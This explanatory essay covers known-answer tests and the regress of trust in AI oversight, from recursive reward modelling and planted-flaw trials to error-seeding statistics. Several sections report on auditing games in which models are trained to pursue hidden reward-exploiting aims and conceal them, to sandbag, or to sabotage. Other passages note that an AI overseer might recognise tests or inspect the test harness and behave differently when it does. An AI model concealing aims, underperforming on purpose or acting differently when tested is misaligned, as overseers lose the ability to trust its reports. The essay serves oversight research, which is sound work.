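# Known-answer tests and the regress of trust in AI oversight

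## Why does checking an overseer lead to a regress?

A known-answer test measures how well an overseer does its job. In AI safety research, an overseer judges the work of an AI system, and can be a person, another AI system, or a team of both. The tester gives the overseer work whose correct verdict is already known, often because the tester planted a flaw in it, and then compares the overseer's verdict with the correct one.

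When AI systems check other AI systems, someone has to check that the overseers are reliable. If another overseer does this, it needs checking too, and so on without end. This is called the trust regress. Stopping it requires an anchor, a point where the chain of checks depends on something other than another overseer's judgement. Known-answer tests have attracted interest as one proposed anchor.

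### Why people need AI help to judge AI work

The need is already practical in software. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) warned in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a post from OpenAI, that coding systems quickly produce more code than people can thoroughly review. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites a Google company figure that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and engineers approve it. That figure does not show how closely the engineers read the code they approve.

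More reviewers could in principle handle a larger volume of work, but they would not help with work that is too hard for any of them to judge. The alignment researcher Jan Leike raised this concern in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023). As AI improves, it takes on harder tasks, but people's ability to evaluate those tasks reliably does not improve with it. Developers train many models by having people rate outputs and pushing the model towards the ones they prefer. Leike expected this method to start failing at about the point where the tasks become too hard for the raters to evaluate.

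His example was a language model, the writer, that writes an entire code base. The code may contain many subtle bugs, and people are not good at finding them all. So a second model, the finder, reads the code and reports that a particular line, given a particular input, does something the programmer did not intend. A person who would never have spotted the bug can then look at that line and check whether the report is right.

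This works because evaluating something is often easier than producing it. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assumed this for "many tasks we want to solve", but noted that when the whole output is a yes or a no, judging the answer can be as hard as finding it. For those cases, they proposed also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier for people to evaluate than to produce.

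The assumption holds better when the finder reports a bug than when it reports nothing. If the reported bug does not exist, the person discovers the mistake by looking for it. If the finder reports nothing, the person has no specific claim to check, and the code may be sound or the finder may have missed something. Even a reported bug can be hard to verify. Leike acknowledged, when his audience pressed him, that proving a bug exists may take a complicated test case (a piece of code that makes the program fail), which can have bugs of its own. The person then wants a third model, the checker, to check the finder's test cases and look for bugs the finder missed.

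### Building the chain on purpose

In recursive oversight, people use AI systems they have judged at one level to help them judge more capable systems at the next. The version that Leike and colleagues proposed, recursive reward modelling, starts from an ordinary reward model, which learns from a user's feedback to score behaviour. An agent then learns by trial and error to earn high scores. In step 1 the user trains an agent A₁ in this way, without help. In step *k* the user trains agent A*ₖ* with the help of the previous agent, A*ₖ*₋₁, which might summarise material, supply background information, interpret A*ₖ*'s internal workings or solve a sub-problem that the user has separated out.

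One of their examples is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading and grading whole novels would take the user far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing a novel. The recursion requires each assistant's task to be easier and narrower than the task of the agent under evaluation. Together, the assistants' tasks must also cover every aspect of the result, because training can push an unassessed aspect in any direction.

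Leike and colleagues compared the set-up to formulas in logic. Simple reward modelling resembles ∃*x* φ(*x*), "there is an *x* for which φ holds". The agent proposes *x* and the user checks φ. One level up, the formula is ∃*x* ∀*y* φ(*x*, *y*), "there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, φ holds". In the code example, *x* is the code base, *y* is an alleged bug, and φ(*x*, *y*) means that inspection shows *y* is not a bug in *x*. The code base is sound if φ holds for every possible *y*. The weak point is that the person inspects only the *y*'s that the finder came up with. To conclude that φ holds for every *y*, the person has to assume that the finder would have come up with a real bug if there had been one.

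In the 2023 talk Leike sorted tasks into levels according to the help that people need to judge them.

- Level 1 contains the tasks that people can evaluate reliably by themselves.
- Level 2 contains those that people can evaluate reliably with an assistant trained only on level-1 tasks.
- Level 3 needs a level-2 assistant, whose own work people can judge only with the help of a level-1 assistant.

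The levels continue upwards in the same way. Leike put writing the code base on level 2, assuming that people can verify each bug report without help. If the proof of a bug is a complicated test case, judging that test case is already a level-2 task, so writing the code base presumably moves up to level 3.

He did not claim to know how to move up these levels safely. He said it quickly becomes hard to know when to trust the assistant, because it has to do tasks that people cannot evaluate directly. He called knowing when to trust it "a core open part" of the scheme. Among other things, he worried that a model might recognise a task's level better than its trainers do. During training at level 3, it might come across a level-4 task, which nobody there can grade, and do anything at all. He also pointed out that people face the same problem without AI when they run a company or rely on experts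 in an unfamiliar field. He guessed that they handle it worse at higher levels, and that this partly explains why institutions so often fail to serve their purpose.

### The argument

The difficulty of knowing when to trust the assistant becomes a regress if the only way to find out is to ask another overseer. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. People should rely on an overseer's verdicts about work they cannot judge themselves only if they have grounds for thinking the overseer reliable.
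2. Such grounds can come only from another overseer's judgement of those verdicts.
3. That judgement counts only if people have grounds for thinking its source reliable too.
4. No overseer can supply the grounds for its own reliability, whether directly or through others that depend on its word.
5. So grounds for trusting any overseer require grounds for trusting a further one, without end.

In the code example, an engineer ships the code because the finder reported no bugs. She trusts the finder because the checker went over its work and found nothing missing. If someone asks why she trusts the checker, she can name a fourth model or a colleague, but then the same question applies to that model or colleague.

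The finder may catch every bug, and the code may be perfect, but the conclusion is that the engineer has no way of showing it.

For level-1 tasks, the chain of checks ends with a person, because people can look at each piece of the assistant's work and see whether it is right. But they want the assistant for work they cannot check this way. Success on level 1 supports trust on level 2 only if the assistant does as well on the harder tasks as on the easy ones, and the person cannot observe whether it does. Leike and colleagues compared the hoped-for result to a proof by induction, which shows that a statement is true of the number 1, and that if it is true of any number it is true of the next, so it is true of them all. Here the claim would be that A₁ is aligned with the user's intentions, and that an aligned assistant always allows the user to train an aligned successor. They made this conditional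 on bounding the accumulation of errors, and left open whether an assistant's mistakes would grow from step to step or whether training could dampen them. Induction requires the property to hold in full at each step, so over many steps it is not enough for each assistant to be almost as well aligned as the last.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a preprint that treats the regress mathematically, attributes the failure to a lack of grounding, not to the length of the chain. It argues that even a short chain ends with an evaluator whose adequacy nobody has certified. Its model describes each agent by the differences it can perceive. Suppose the engineer cannot tell two functions apart in soundness, but the finder passes one and rejects the other. She learns that the finder draws a distinction she doesn't, but not whether it rejected the right one, because she sees no reason to give the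 two functions different verdicts.

### Three old ways out

Philosophers have known the general form of this problem since antiquity. Sextus Empiricus, in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, written around 200 CE, reports five patterns of argument that sceptics used to get opponents to suspend judgement, which later writers credit to Agrippa. Three of them form what philosophers now call Agrippa's trilemma: anyone who keeps having to justify a claim will go on for ever, argue in a circle, or stop at something unsupported. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Skepticism* (2010) suggests that the patterns may apply to anything that can make something else credible, not only to proofs. On that reading, they also apply to a code reviewer's verdict.

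Going on forever would mean adding a checker for each checker. Sextus Empiricus objects that such an argument has no starting point. A few modern philosophers, the infinitists, accept the endless series. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they hold that a finite mind can have infinitely many beliefs in the form of dispositions. For example, someone may be ready to agree that 2 is greater than 1, that 3 is greater than 1, and so on, without ever having thought about most of these claims. It is hard to see how this would apply to code review, where being ready to run another check does not replace running it and the budget covers only a handful of checks. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) states that a finite tower of AI supervisors has an uncertified top, while an infinite one never reaches a certified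 base.

Trust becomes circular if the finder is used to validate the checker and the checker to validate the finder. Something close to this can happen for ordinary engineering reasons. In a talk that shares its title with the OpenAI post, Trębacz (2025) described a system in which a model reviews every proposed change to the company's internal code, with the reviewer and the code generator both part of the same Codex model. Developers provide some outside check because they see the reviews, and more than 80% of their reactions were positive. But they are reacting to the comments in a review, so their ratings provide little evidence about the bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz also listed over-reliance by developers as a new risk.

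Coherentists, who defend circular justification, reply that beliefs support one another as a network and should be judged by how well the whole fits together. The usual objection is that a paranoid person's beliefs may fit together perfectly and have no connection to reality. Two overseers can likewise agree and both be wrong, especially if they are alike. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, therefore refuses to count one language model's answer as independent support for another's, reasoning that both produce errors by the same mechanism. Agreement between overseers that go wrong in different ways is stronger evidence, but somebody still has to establish that their errors differ.

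The remaining option is to stop the chain of checks somewhere. The crude way to do this is for the company to declare that its largest model, or its most senior engineer, is trustworthy and allow no further questions. Sextus Empiricus had two good objections to this kind of assumption. First, anyone else has an equal right to assume the opposite. Second, if assumptions are allowed, one may as well assume the point in dispute. Here, that would mean assuming that the code base is sound and doing without the finder and the checker.

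Foundationalists think there is a better way to stop the regress. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, they hold that some beliefs rest on something other than a belief, such as a perceptual experience, and that the regress ends there without a bare assumption. The equivalent in oversight is to deny step 2 of the argument above and look for grounds other than another overseer's judgement.

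### A key in place of a judge

A known-answer test is meant to supply such grounds. Suppose an engineer takes a module that the company has already accepted and alters one comparison, so that a loop runs one step too far. She records the change and its line number, say 212, as the answer key, then gives the module to the finder. If the finder reports an error at line 212, it has found the planted flaw; otherwise, it has missed it. A short script can score the result by comparing the two line numbers. Nobody has to be better than the finder at finding bugs, and in this simplest case the test needs no further overseer.

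The key also lets the engineer count the finder's silence as a miss. She could not do this on a live task, meaning real work with no answer key, because silence there was ambiguous. Leike recommended a similar test in the same talk where he admitted that he did not know when to trust the assistant, and he told his audience that the test was the one idea to take away.

The move closely resembles one in philosophy. We seem to need a reliable method to tell which verdicts are right, but we also seem to need some verdicts already known to be right to tell which methods are reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* traces this "wheel" back to Sextus as well. The twentieth-century philosopher Roderick Chisholm preferred to start with particular cases and judge methods by them, though he conceded that this begs the question because the cases are themselves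 assumptions. A known-answer test also starts with particular cases, but the tester has more reason to trust them than Chisholm did. If the engineer read the original and altered modules side by side without labels, she might not be able to tell which contains the fault, but she knows it is in the altered one because she put it there.

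## How can an answer be known before the overseer gives it?

An answer like the engineer's is known by construction, because it follows from how she made the test item. Many answer keys instead record a person's judgment, as when a senior programmer reads a module and tells the tester that line 212 is wrong.

If somebody disputes the key, the engineer can show the two versions of the file and point to the change. A tester who relied on the senior programmer can only appeal to that programmer's judgment, and the regress starts again. Expert keys can still be very good, especially when several experts agree independently. But any mistakes the experts make affect every score, and experts can write keys only for work they can judge.

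Testers can depend less on experts by adding flaws to accepted work, building a problem backwards from its solution, withholding information from the overseer, or training a defect into a model.

### Damaging accepted work

Anyone who wants to measure oversight, Leike said in his 2023 talk, needs tasks that come from the real world, are too hard for people to judge unaided, and have a verdict that somebody knows. These requirements conflict, because a real task that nobody can evaluate normally has no known verdict. Leike credited a way round this to his colleague William Saunders, and called it a randomised controlled trial with perturbed answers. It works like this:

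1. The tester takes a real request and a model's response to it. Say the response tells a traveller that a train leaving at 14:40 and taking 95 minutes arrives at 16:15.
2. A person or an AI system introduces a flaw, for example by changing 16:15 to 16:25, and records it. (Repairing an existing flaw would also work, but introducing one is usually easier.)
3. The tester discards flaws that are too obvious, for instance by showing them to people and keeping the ones they miss.
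4. Each evaluator sees either the original or the damaged response, chosen at random.
5. Some evaluators work alone, and others get the kind of assistance the tester wants to measure, such as a model's critique of the response.
6. The evaluators say whether the response is flawed and, if so, where. The tester compares the two groups.

An evaluator who saw both versions could look for the difference, which nobody can do on a live task. The tester asks for the flaw's location because an evaluator could answer a yes-or-no question correctly half the time by guessing. The tester can then compare the groups' detection rates (the share of flawed items in which each group found the flaw).

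A member of Leike's audience objected that evaluators might detect the edit instead of the flaw. An alteration can change the style or statistics of a text, so a sensitive enough evaluator would pick out altered responses even if the alterations did no harm. Leike agreed that flawed responses should resemble natural ones, and said it was an open question how much trouble this would cause in practice. One remedy would be to make a harmless edit to the sound versions as well, so that signs of editing no longer reveal which responses are flawed. Leike also worried about using the same AI system to plant the flaws and to assist the evaluators, since it might recognise the sort of flaw it would plant.

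Testers also have to stop an AI overseer from finding the flaw by inspecting the test itself. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited medical prediction models that it could only query through a calculator tool. The testers planted the flaw inside the tool. They checked beforehand that each flawed model returned results in the same form as its clean version for every call, and they saved all the calls to look for attempts to inspect the tool.

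### The critiques study of 2022

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues ran an early trial of this kind at OpenAI, reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). The work being evaluated was a set of short summaries, each covering one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. For each question, they collected one summary from a model, an honest one from a paid labeller, and one that the same labeller wrote with a deliberate flaw meant to be hard to detect. The labeller wrote the flawed summary from scratch rather than editing an existing one, and recorded what was wrong with it.

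Other labellers then listed as many criticisms of a summary as they could. Half of them also saw eight critiques written by a model. The experiment had six conditions, because labellers judged three kinds of summary, each with and without the model's critiques.

On the model's summaries, unassisted labellers found something to criticise in 54% of cases and assisted labellers in 78%. The critiques may have helped labellers find real flaws, or labellers may have accepted bad criticisms that sounded convincing. Saunders and colleagues used the misleading summaries to decide between these explanations. The writers of these summaries checked whether the other labellers had found the intended flaw. Assisted labellers found it 45% of the time and unassisted labellers 27%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points on each figure. If the two groups are treated as independent, the gap is about two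 and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The writers also judged about the same share of criticisms valid in both groups (71% with assistance and 73% without), which suggests that the model's critiques had not made the labellers gullible.

Even with assistance, the labellers missed more than half of the planted flaws, although the task was fairly easy. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people need only about ten minutes to evaluate such a summary. The study is good evidence that this kind of trial can be run and can detect an effect, but weak evidence about work that people cannot judge. OpenAI later applied the approach to code by having contractors insert bugs for a reviewing model called CriticGPT to find.

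### Known flaws and unknown soundness

If the change really does harm, which a failing test can confirm, the engineer knows that the altered module contains a flaw. But she does not know that the original was sound, since the company's acceptance of it means only that its reviewers found nothing wrong.

This asymmetry affects every test with planted flaws. Planting a flaw guarantees that a module is unsound, because one bad line is enough. No comparable edit can guarantee that a module is sound, since that requires there to be no bad lines anywhere in it.

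Suppose the finder reports an error at line 340, which the engineer never touched. The finder may be wrong, or it may have found a natural flaw, which the module's programmer introduced by accident. The answer key has no entry for line 340, so somebody has to judge the report. In the 2022 study, too, labellers made criticisms that the writers had not planned for but accepted as valid.

The tester can therefore be much surer of the detection rate than of the false-alarm rate, the share of sound items that the overseer wrongly calls flawed. The tester knows that the flaws used to measure detection are there, but has only somebody's opinion that the other items are sound. If that opinion is wrong, the test underrates the overseers people most want, because an overseer that notices more than the original reviewers will report real errors that the tester counts as false alarms.

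Comparing a module with a deliberately flawed copy helps to some extent. The engineer may not know whether either version is sound, but she knows the altered one is worse. If the finder flags line 340 in both versions and line 212 only in the altered one, the difference between its reports comes from the planted flaw. She can then measure how sensitive the finder is to that flaw, but she still doesn't know whether line 340 is faulty.

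### Building the problem from its solution

For some problems, the tester can know the whole answer. Suppose she picks the numbers 2, 3 and −5 and multiplies out (*x* − 2)(*x* − 3)(*x* + 5), which gives *x*³ − 19*x* + 30. She then asks a model to find the roots of this polynomial, the values of *x* for which it equals zero, and asks an overseer to judge the reply. A polynomial of this degree has at most three roots, so she knows them all. She can therefore identify a false alarm, where the overseer rejects a correct reply, as confidently as a miss, where it accepts a wrong one. She does not need to know how to solve a cubic equation, and some problems built this way are too hard for any person to solve.

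In other cases the tester knows one correct answer but not every correct answer. In a satisfiability puzzle, the solver must assign true or false to each variable so that every clause in a formula is true. A tester can build such a puzzle by choosing the values first and writing only clauses that those values satisfy. Other values may work as well, so she cannot mark a reply wrong just because it differs from hers. But a simple program can check any reply by testing it against each clause.

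Saunders and colleagues' synthetic tasks included solving satisfiability puzzles, adding six-digit numbers and alphabetizing lists of words. They wrote programs to decide whether an answer was right and whether a criticism of it was valid. But in the summary experiment, a person had to decide whether a labeller's criticism matched the intended flaw.

People can rarely construct a problem from its answer in the kinds of work they care about. Nobody knows how to start from sound legal advice and construct the client's problem that it resolves. An overseer that judges work on polynomials well may also judge a code base poorly, so the tester gains certainty about the answer but loses the realism that Leike asked for.

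### Withholding information

The tester can also use real material and withhold part of it. Suppose a module crashed after its release, and engineers traced the crash to a missing check. The tester gives the finder the module as it was before the repair and withholds the crash report. She knows about the flaw because the module later crashed, so she needs no special skill at reading code.

A related design, called sandwiching, withholds expert help from the people overseeing a model. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned it into an experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The researchers choose a task on which a model does better than non-expert participants but worse than experts. The participants must get reliable work out of the model on their own, and the experts judge only the final result. In Cotra's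 example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model without asking a doctor or consulting the medical literature. The design is meant to put participants in the position everyone will be in once models surpass the best experts, except that experts can still check whether the participants succeeded.

Bowman and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with existing answer keys in place of the experts. One set, MMLU, consists of exam questions that often need specialised knowledge. The other, QuALITY, asks about stories of around 5,000 words. Reading one normally takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five, while the model they were chatting with had the full text. The percentages of correct answers were:

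| | MMLU | QuALITY, with time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participants with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Participants with the model, voting together | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

Participants working with the unreliable model did better than either the participants or the model did alone. The answer keys also revealed mistakes that the participants could not see. When their joint vote expressed the greatest possible confidence, the answer was wrong 19% of the time on MMLU and 12% of the time on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept the model's false claims because the claims sounded plausible.

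The experiment was small, with four participants per task after the researchers removed one from each group for doing better without help than the model did. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so unlike real overseers, they never had to work out for themselves when their method had become reliable enough to use.

A tester who withholds information from the overseer knows more than the overseer but can still be wrong. The QuALITY answer key, for example, depends on people who had time to read the stories and understood them. When an audience member suggested sandwiching, Leike called it a good method but less general than planting flaws, because it needs trustworthy experts.

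### Mixing planted flaws with expert judgement

Much of the available test material combines construction with expert opinion. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets of long solutions and arguments, with notes on any flaws.

| Dataset | Contents | Source of the flaws | Basis of the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 problems in mathematics, science and finance | GPT-4 altered solutions that experts had written | The researchers reviewed each alteration |
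| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 advanced science questions | GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions, and experts revised most of them | Specialists, most with a doctorate, checked the solutions |
| Python650 | 648 programming problems | GPT-4 inserted bugs into about half of the solutions | Test cases, then two programmers |
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical exam questions | GPT-4 made its own mistakes | The exam's key and two clinicians |
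| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban | Two GPT models argued for both the right and the wrong answer | At least two specialists judged every sentence |

The Python bugs have the most reliable answer key, because a program that fails a valid test case is wrong regardless of anyone's opinion. Producing a reliable key for the other datasets takes a lot of work. While reviewing the altered TheoremQA solutions, Recchia and colleagues found mistakes in the original data, so they could not assume that even expert solutions were correct. In 97 of the 319 medical questions, neither clinician chose the answer in the exam's key. The researchers could not tell whether the clinicians or the key were wrong, and left these questions out of their results.

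What experts know about a test can also influence their verdicts. Partway through the medical work, the researchers told the clinicians that the model did badly on these questions. One clinician agreed with the model 69% of the time before this warning and 58% afterwards. The questions also changed, so the warning may not explain the whole drop. Whether a program contains a planted bug doesn't depend on what reviewers have been told.

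Recchia and colleagues then tested models from 2024 and early 2025 as overseers. On the medical questions, almost all did better than a single clinician, who sorted correct answers from flawed ones with 58% accuracy and identified the error in 34% of the flawed ones. The answer key drew on several clinicians' opinions, so a panel might have done better. On Lojban, every model did much worse than an expert, who identified the error in 87% of the flawed sentences. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that gap may have closed.

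The medical result points to a limit of answer keys written by experts. Once an overseer is better than those experts, a disagreement with the key may be their mistake rather than the overseer's, and the score doesn't show which. A tester who planted a flaw herself knows that the overseer is wrong if it misses that flaw.

### Training a defect into a model

Sometimes people want to know about a model as a whole, particularly whether it pursues a hidden aim. A tester can plant such an aim, for example by training a model to put chocolate in every recipe, and then give the model to auditors who know nothing about the training. If the auditors report that the model favors chocolate, they have found the planted aim.

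In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this on a larger scale at the AI company Anthropic. They trained a model on invented documents that described 52 fictional errors in the reward models that score behaviour during training, such as overrating recipes with chocolate in them. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors and to hide that it was doing so. They wanted it to acquire a general aim of doing whatever reward models rate highly, even when users would not like the result.

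Planting an aim is less direct than editing a line of code, because the researchers controlled the training but not what the model learned from it. They therefore tested whether the model had learned the aim, and found that it also exploited the five errors they had not trained it to exploit, as well as new ones described in a prompt.

Four teams then audited the model. To succeed, a team had to trace the model's odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself to the supposed errors of reward models, and identify more than 90% of those errors. Some teams received the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and some could use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features people can interpret.

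| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | Succeeded |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 31 | Succeeded |
| 3 | Weights and training data, without sparse autoencoders | 10 | Succeeded |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | More than 70 | Failed |

The hours given for the successful teams are the time they took to find the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 texts in a sample of training data. These documents may have made the game too easy for those teams, because a model that acquires a bad aim by accident might not have read any documents describing it. The teams also differed in size and background, so the results are a poor guide to which auditing tools work best.

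Human auditors cannot repeat an auditing game because they know the answer after the first round. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported on AI auditors instead, one of which uncovered 7 of 10 implanted behaviours. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the game's model from a publicly available one so that others could practise on it.

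The largest collection of this kind is the more recent *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong. An AI auditor made ten guesses about each model, and another model decided whether any guess was right. The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the models, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. But its average success across tools ranged from 22% to 51%, depending on how the researchers had trained the model to adopt the behaviour and conceal it. A score on such a test therefore depends on how the behaviour was planted as well as on the auditor's skill.

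Testers also need models without a planted defect, to measure how often auditors raise false alarms. Although training can add a defect, no training step proves that a model has none. The AuditBench researchers acknowledged that they had not removed quirks that their base model already had, so an auditor might report a real problem that was missing from the key. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a search for models that deliberately underperform on tests, in which three of the five models were supposed to be benign. A referee reviewed how those three had been made and read transcripts of their behaviour before accepting them, so their key depended on the referee's judgement.

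In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI auditor identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. The saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, so they were easier to tell apart from the benign models.

An auditor in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) did much worse. It read answers from a Llama model with no quirk trained into it and had to describe the model's hidden quirk or conclude that there was none. When the prompt forbade the model to deny having a goal, the auditor correctly concluded that there was no quirk in only 8% of attempts, compared with about half under two other prompts. Under the first prompt, it typically reported that the model had the goal of maximising user engagement. The researchers counted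 this as a false alarm because nobody had planted such a goal, but they noted that a goal that vague could plausibly be attributed to most models.

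## What does a score on known-answer items prove?

Suppose the engineer plants a flaw in each of 300 modules, and the finder reports 285 of them, a detection rate of 95%. She now knows how the finder did on those 300 modules. But she wants to know how it will do on next month's code, which has no planted flaws and no answer key. To get from the test to the live work she needs four premises:

1. The answer key is right.
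2. Planted flaws are about as easy to catch as natural ones.
3. The finder behaves the same way on test items as on live work.
4. The test items are as difficult as the live tasks.

If all four hold, she can expect the finder to catch about 95% of the flaws in the new code.

Building the answer into the item supports only premise 1. It may even weaken premise 2, because a flaw someone invents for a test can differ from one a programmer makes by accident.

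### What happens if a premise fails

If the answer key is wrong, the score measures agreement with whoever wrote it. The score will be too high for an overseer that shares the writer's blind spots and too low for one that notices more than the writer did. Adding test items doesn't help, because it only measures agreement with the writer more precisely.

If planted flaws are easier to catch than natural ones, the score is too high. It can also be too low, because in the procedure Leike described, the tester throws out obvious flaws. Programmers make obvious mistakes too, and the finder may catch a larger share of those than of the planted flaws.

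Premise 3 can fail for people as well as for AI systems. A reviewer who knows that half of her modules contain a flaw will probably search harder than one who expects a flaw in one out of a hundred. An AI overseer might recognise a test and take more care over it. Its score would then accurately reflect its performance on tests but be a poor guide to its performance on other work, however many items the tester used.

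Premise 4 is separate from premise 2, because a flaw can be realistic while the work around it is too easy. A loop that runs one step too far is harder to spot in a system of 2,000 files than in a module of 40 lines. If the live tasks are harder than the test items, the score supports trust only up to the difficulty of the items, and any trust beyond that is extrapolation. Premise 4 is especially hard to meet in recursive oversight, because the work gets harder at every level.

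Two failures may happen to cancel out, for instance if the planted flaws are unusually subtle and the live tasks unusually hard. The score is 95% whether or not the premises hold, so the engineer can't use it to check them.

### How many items are enough?

Even if all four premises hold, chance affects the score. The calculations below use *d* for an overseer's detection rate and *f* for its false-alarm rate. (Medical statisticians call *d* the sensitivity of a test and 1 − *f* its specificity.) A tester needs to measure both, because an overseer could detect every flaw by reporting every line of every module.

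Even if the finder had caught all 300 planted flaws, it might still miss others of the same kind. If it misses a share *m* of such flaws, its chance of catching all *n* in a test is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 1% and 300 items, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A finder with a miss rate of 1% or more would therefore have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score, which statisticians express as 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%.

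By what statisticians call the rule of three, a test of *n* items without a miss puts the 95% upper bound on the miss rate at about 3/*n*. Lowering the bound to 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 items without a miss. The difference between a 1% and a 0.01% miss rate matters when an overseer handles a lot of work. Out of a million flawed modules, a finder lets 10,000 through at the higher rate and 100 at the lower.

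Few existing test sets are close to that size. Recchia and colleagues' Python dataset has 648 problems, about half of them with a bug, so even a perfect score on it would be consistent with a miss rate of nearly 1%. The rule also assumes that the overseer's results on different items are independent. An auditor that succeeded on all 56 AuditBench models would have an upper bound of about 5% on its miss rate. But those models share 14 hidden behaviours. If the auditor tends to recognise a given behaviour either in every model or in none, the test is closer to one of 14 items, and the bound is about 19%.

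A high score is also weaker evidence when the overseer was chosen because it scored best among several. If a company tests 20 finders that each miss 1% of flaws, it can expect about one of them to get through 300 items without a miss. That finder is no better than the others, but the company would need to test it again on new items to learn this.

### When flaws are rare

Testers usually make a large share of their items flawed, because they learn nothing about detection from sound ones. In live work, flaws may be much rarer. Suppose 1% of modules are flawed, and the finder has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. In 10,000 modules the engineer would expect:

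| | Finder raises an alarm | Finder passes the module | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are real. On a test with equal numbers of flawed and sound modules, about 95% of the same finder's alarms would be real. The share is lower here because there are far more sound modules that can trigger false alarms.

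The finder is still useful. A module it passes has about a 0.1% chance of being flawed, compared with 1% before the check. But engineers who find that five out of six alarms are false may stop reading them carefully, and the company would then catch fewer than the 90% of flawed modules that the finder flags.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%. A rate that low is hard to measure when the supposedly sound test items may contain natural flaws. Suppose the true false-alarm rate is 0.9%, but 1% of those items are flawed. The finder catches 90% of the flawed items, and the tester counts these catches as false alarms, which doubles the measured rate to 1.8%.

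### Estimating how many flaws remain

Long before there were AI overseers, software engineers planted flaws in programs to estimate how many real errors remained. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed the method, known as error seeding, in the early 1970s. It was adapted from wildlife surveys, in which biologists release marked fish into a lake and later check what share of their catch is marked.

Suppose the engineer plants 50 flaws in a program, and the finder reports 40 of them and 12 natural ones. The finder has caught 80% of the planted flaws. If natural flaws are equally easy to catch, the 12 are 80% of the natural flaws, so there were 15 in total and 3 are still hidden.

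In general, if the tester plants *t* flaws and the overseer finds *s* flaws, *c* of them planted, the estimated total number of flaws is *st*/*c*. Here that is 52 × 50 ÷ 40 = 65, and subtracting the 50 planted flaws leaves an estimated 15 that the tester didn't plant.

Researchers at the Polytechnic Institute of New York worked out the statistics in *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force. They started from "the rash assumption that basically the process works" and showed that small samples give unstable estimates even then. In one of their examples, a program has 80 errors of its own and 20 planted ones, and a debugger finds 25 in total. If five of those are planted, the estimate of the program's own errors is correct, at 80. If six are planted, it drops to 63, and if four are, it rises to 105. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981) showed how to calculate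 correct confidence limits for Mills's method.

Larger samples reduce sampling error, but they don't help if natural flaws are harder to catch than planted ones. Suppose the finder catches only 40% of natural flaws. The 12 it reported then come from a total of 30, so 18 are still hidden, not the 3 estimated from its score on planted flaws. The engineer would see the same counts, 40 and 12, in either case. Planting only 50 flaws adds less uncertainty. A finder that caught 40 of them could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 67% to 89%, which would put the total number of natural flaws between about 14 and 18 if they were as easy to catch as planted ones.

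The Air Force report had already described this problem. It explains that if some errors are inherently harder to find, the debugger in effect has only the easier ones available, and the estimate covers only those. One remedy it considers is to plant easy, medium and hard errors in the same proportions as the natural ones. In its example, a program has 1,900 natural errors, and the tester plants 60 easy errors, 30 medium and 10 hard. The debugger finds no hard errors, but the estimate is still correct because the planted errors include hard ones that the debugger also missed. If all 100 planted errors had been easy, the same calculation would have given fewer than 1,400 natural errors.

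To plant errors in the right proportions, the tester must already know how hard the natural errors are to detect, including those nobody has found. So the remedy replaces premise 2 with an assumption that is about as hard to check.

The report also describes a version without planted errors, which it credits to M. Hyman. Two people debug the program separately, and the bugs that both find take the place of the planted errors that a debugger finds. If the two use different techniques, the overlap is small and the estimate of the total number of bugs is too high. With two copies of one AI model, the estimate would probably be too low, because the copies would find mostly the same bugs and might also miss the same ones.

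### Correcting for an imperfect judge

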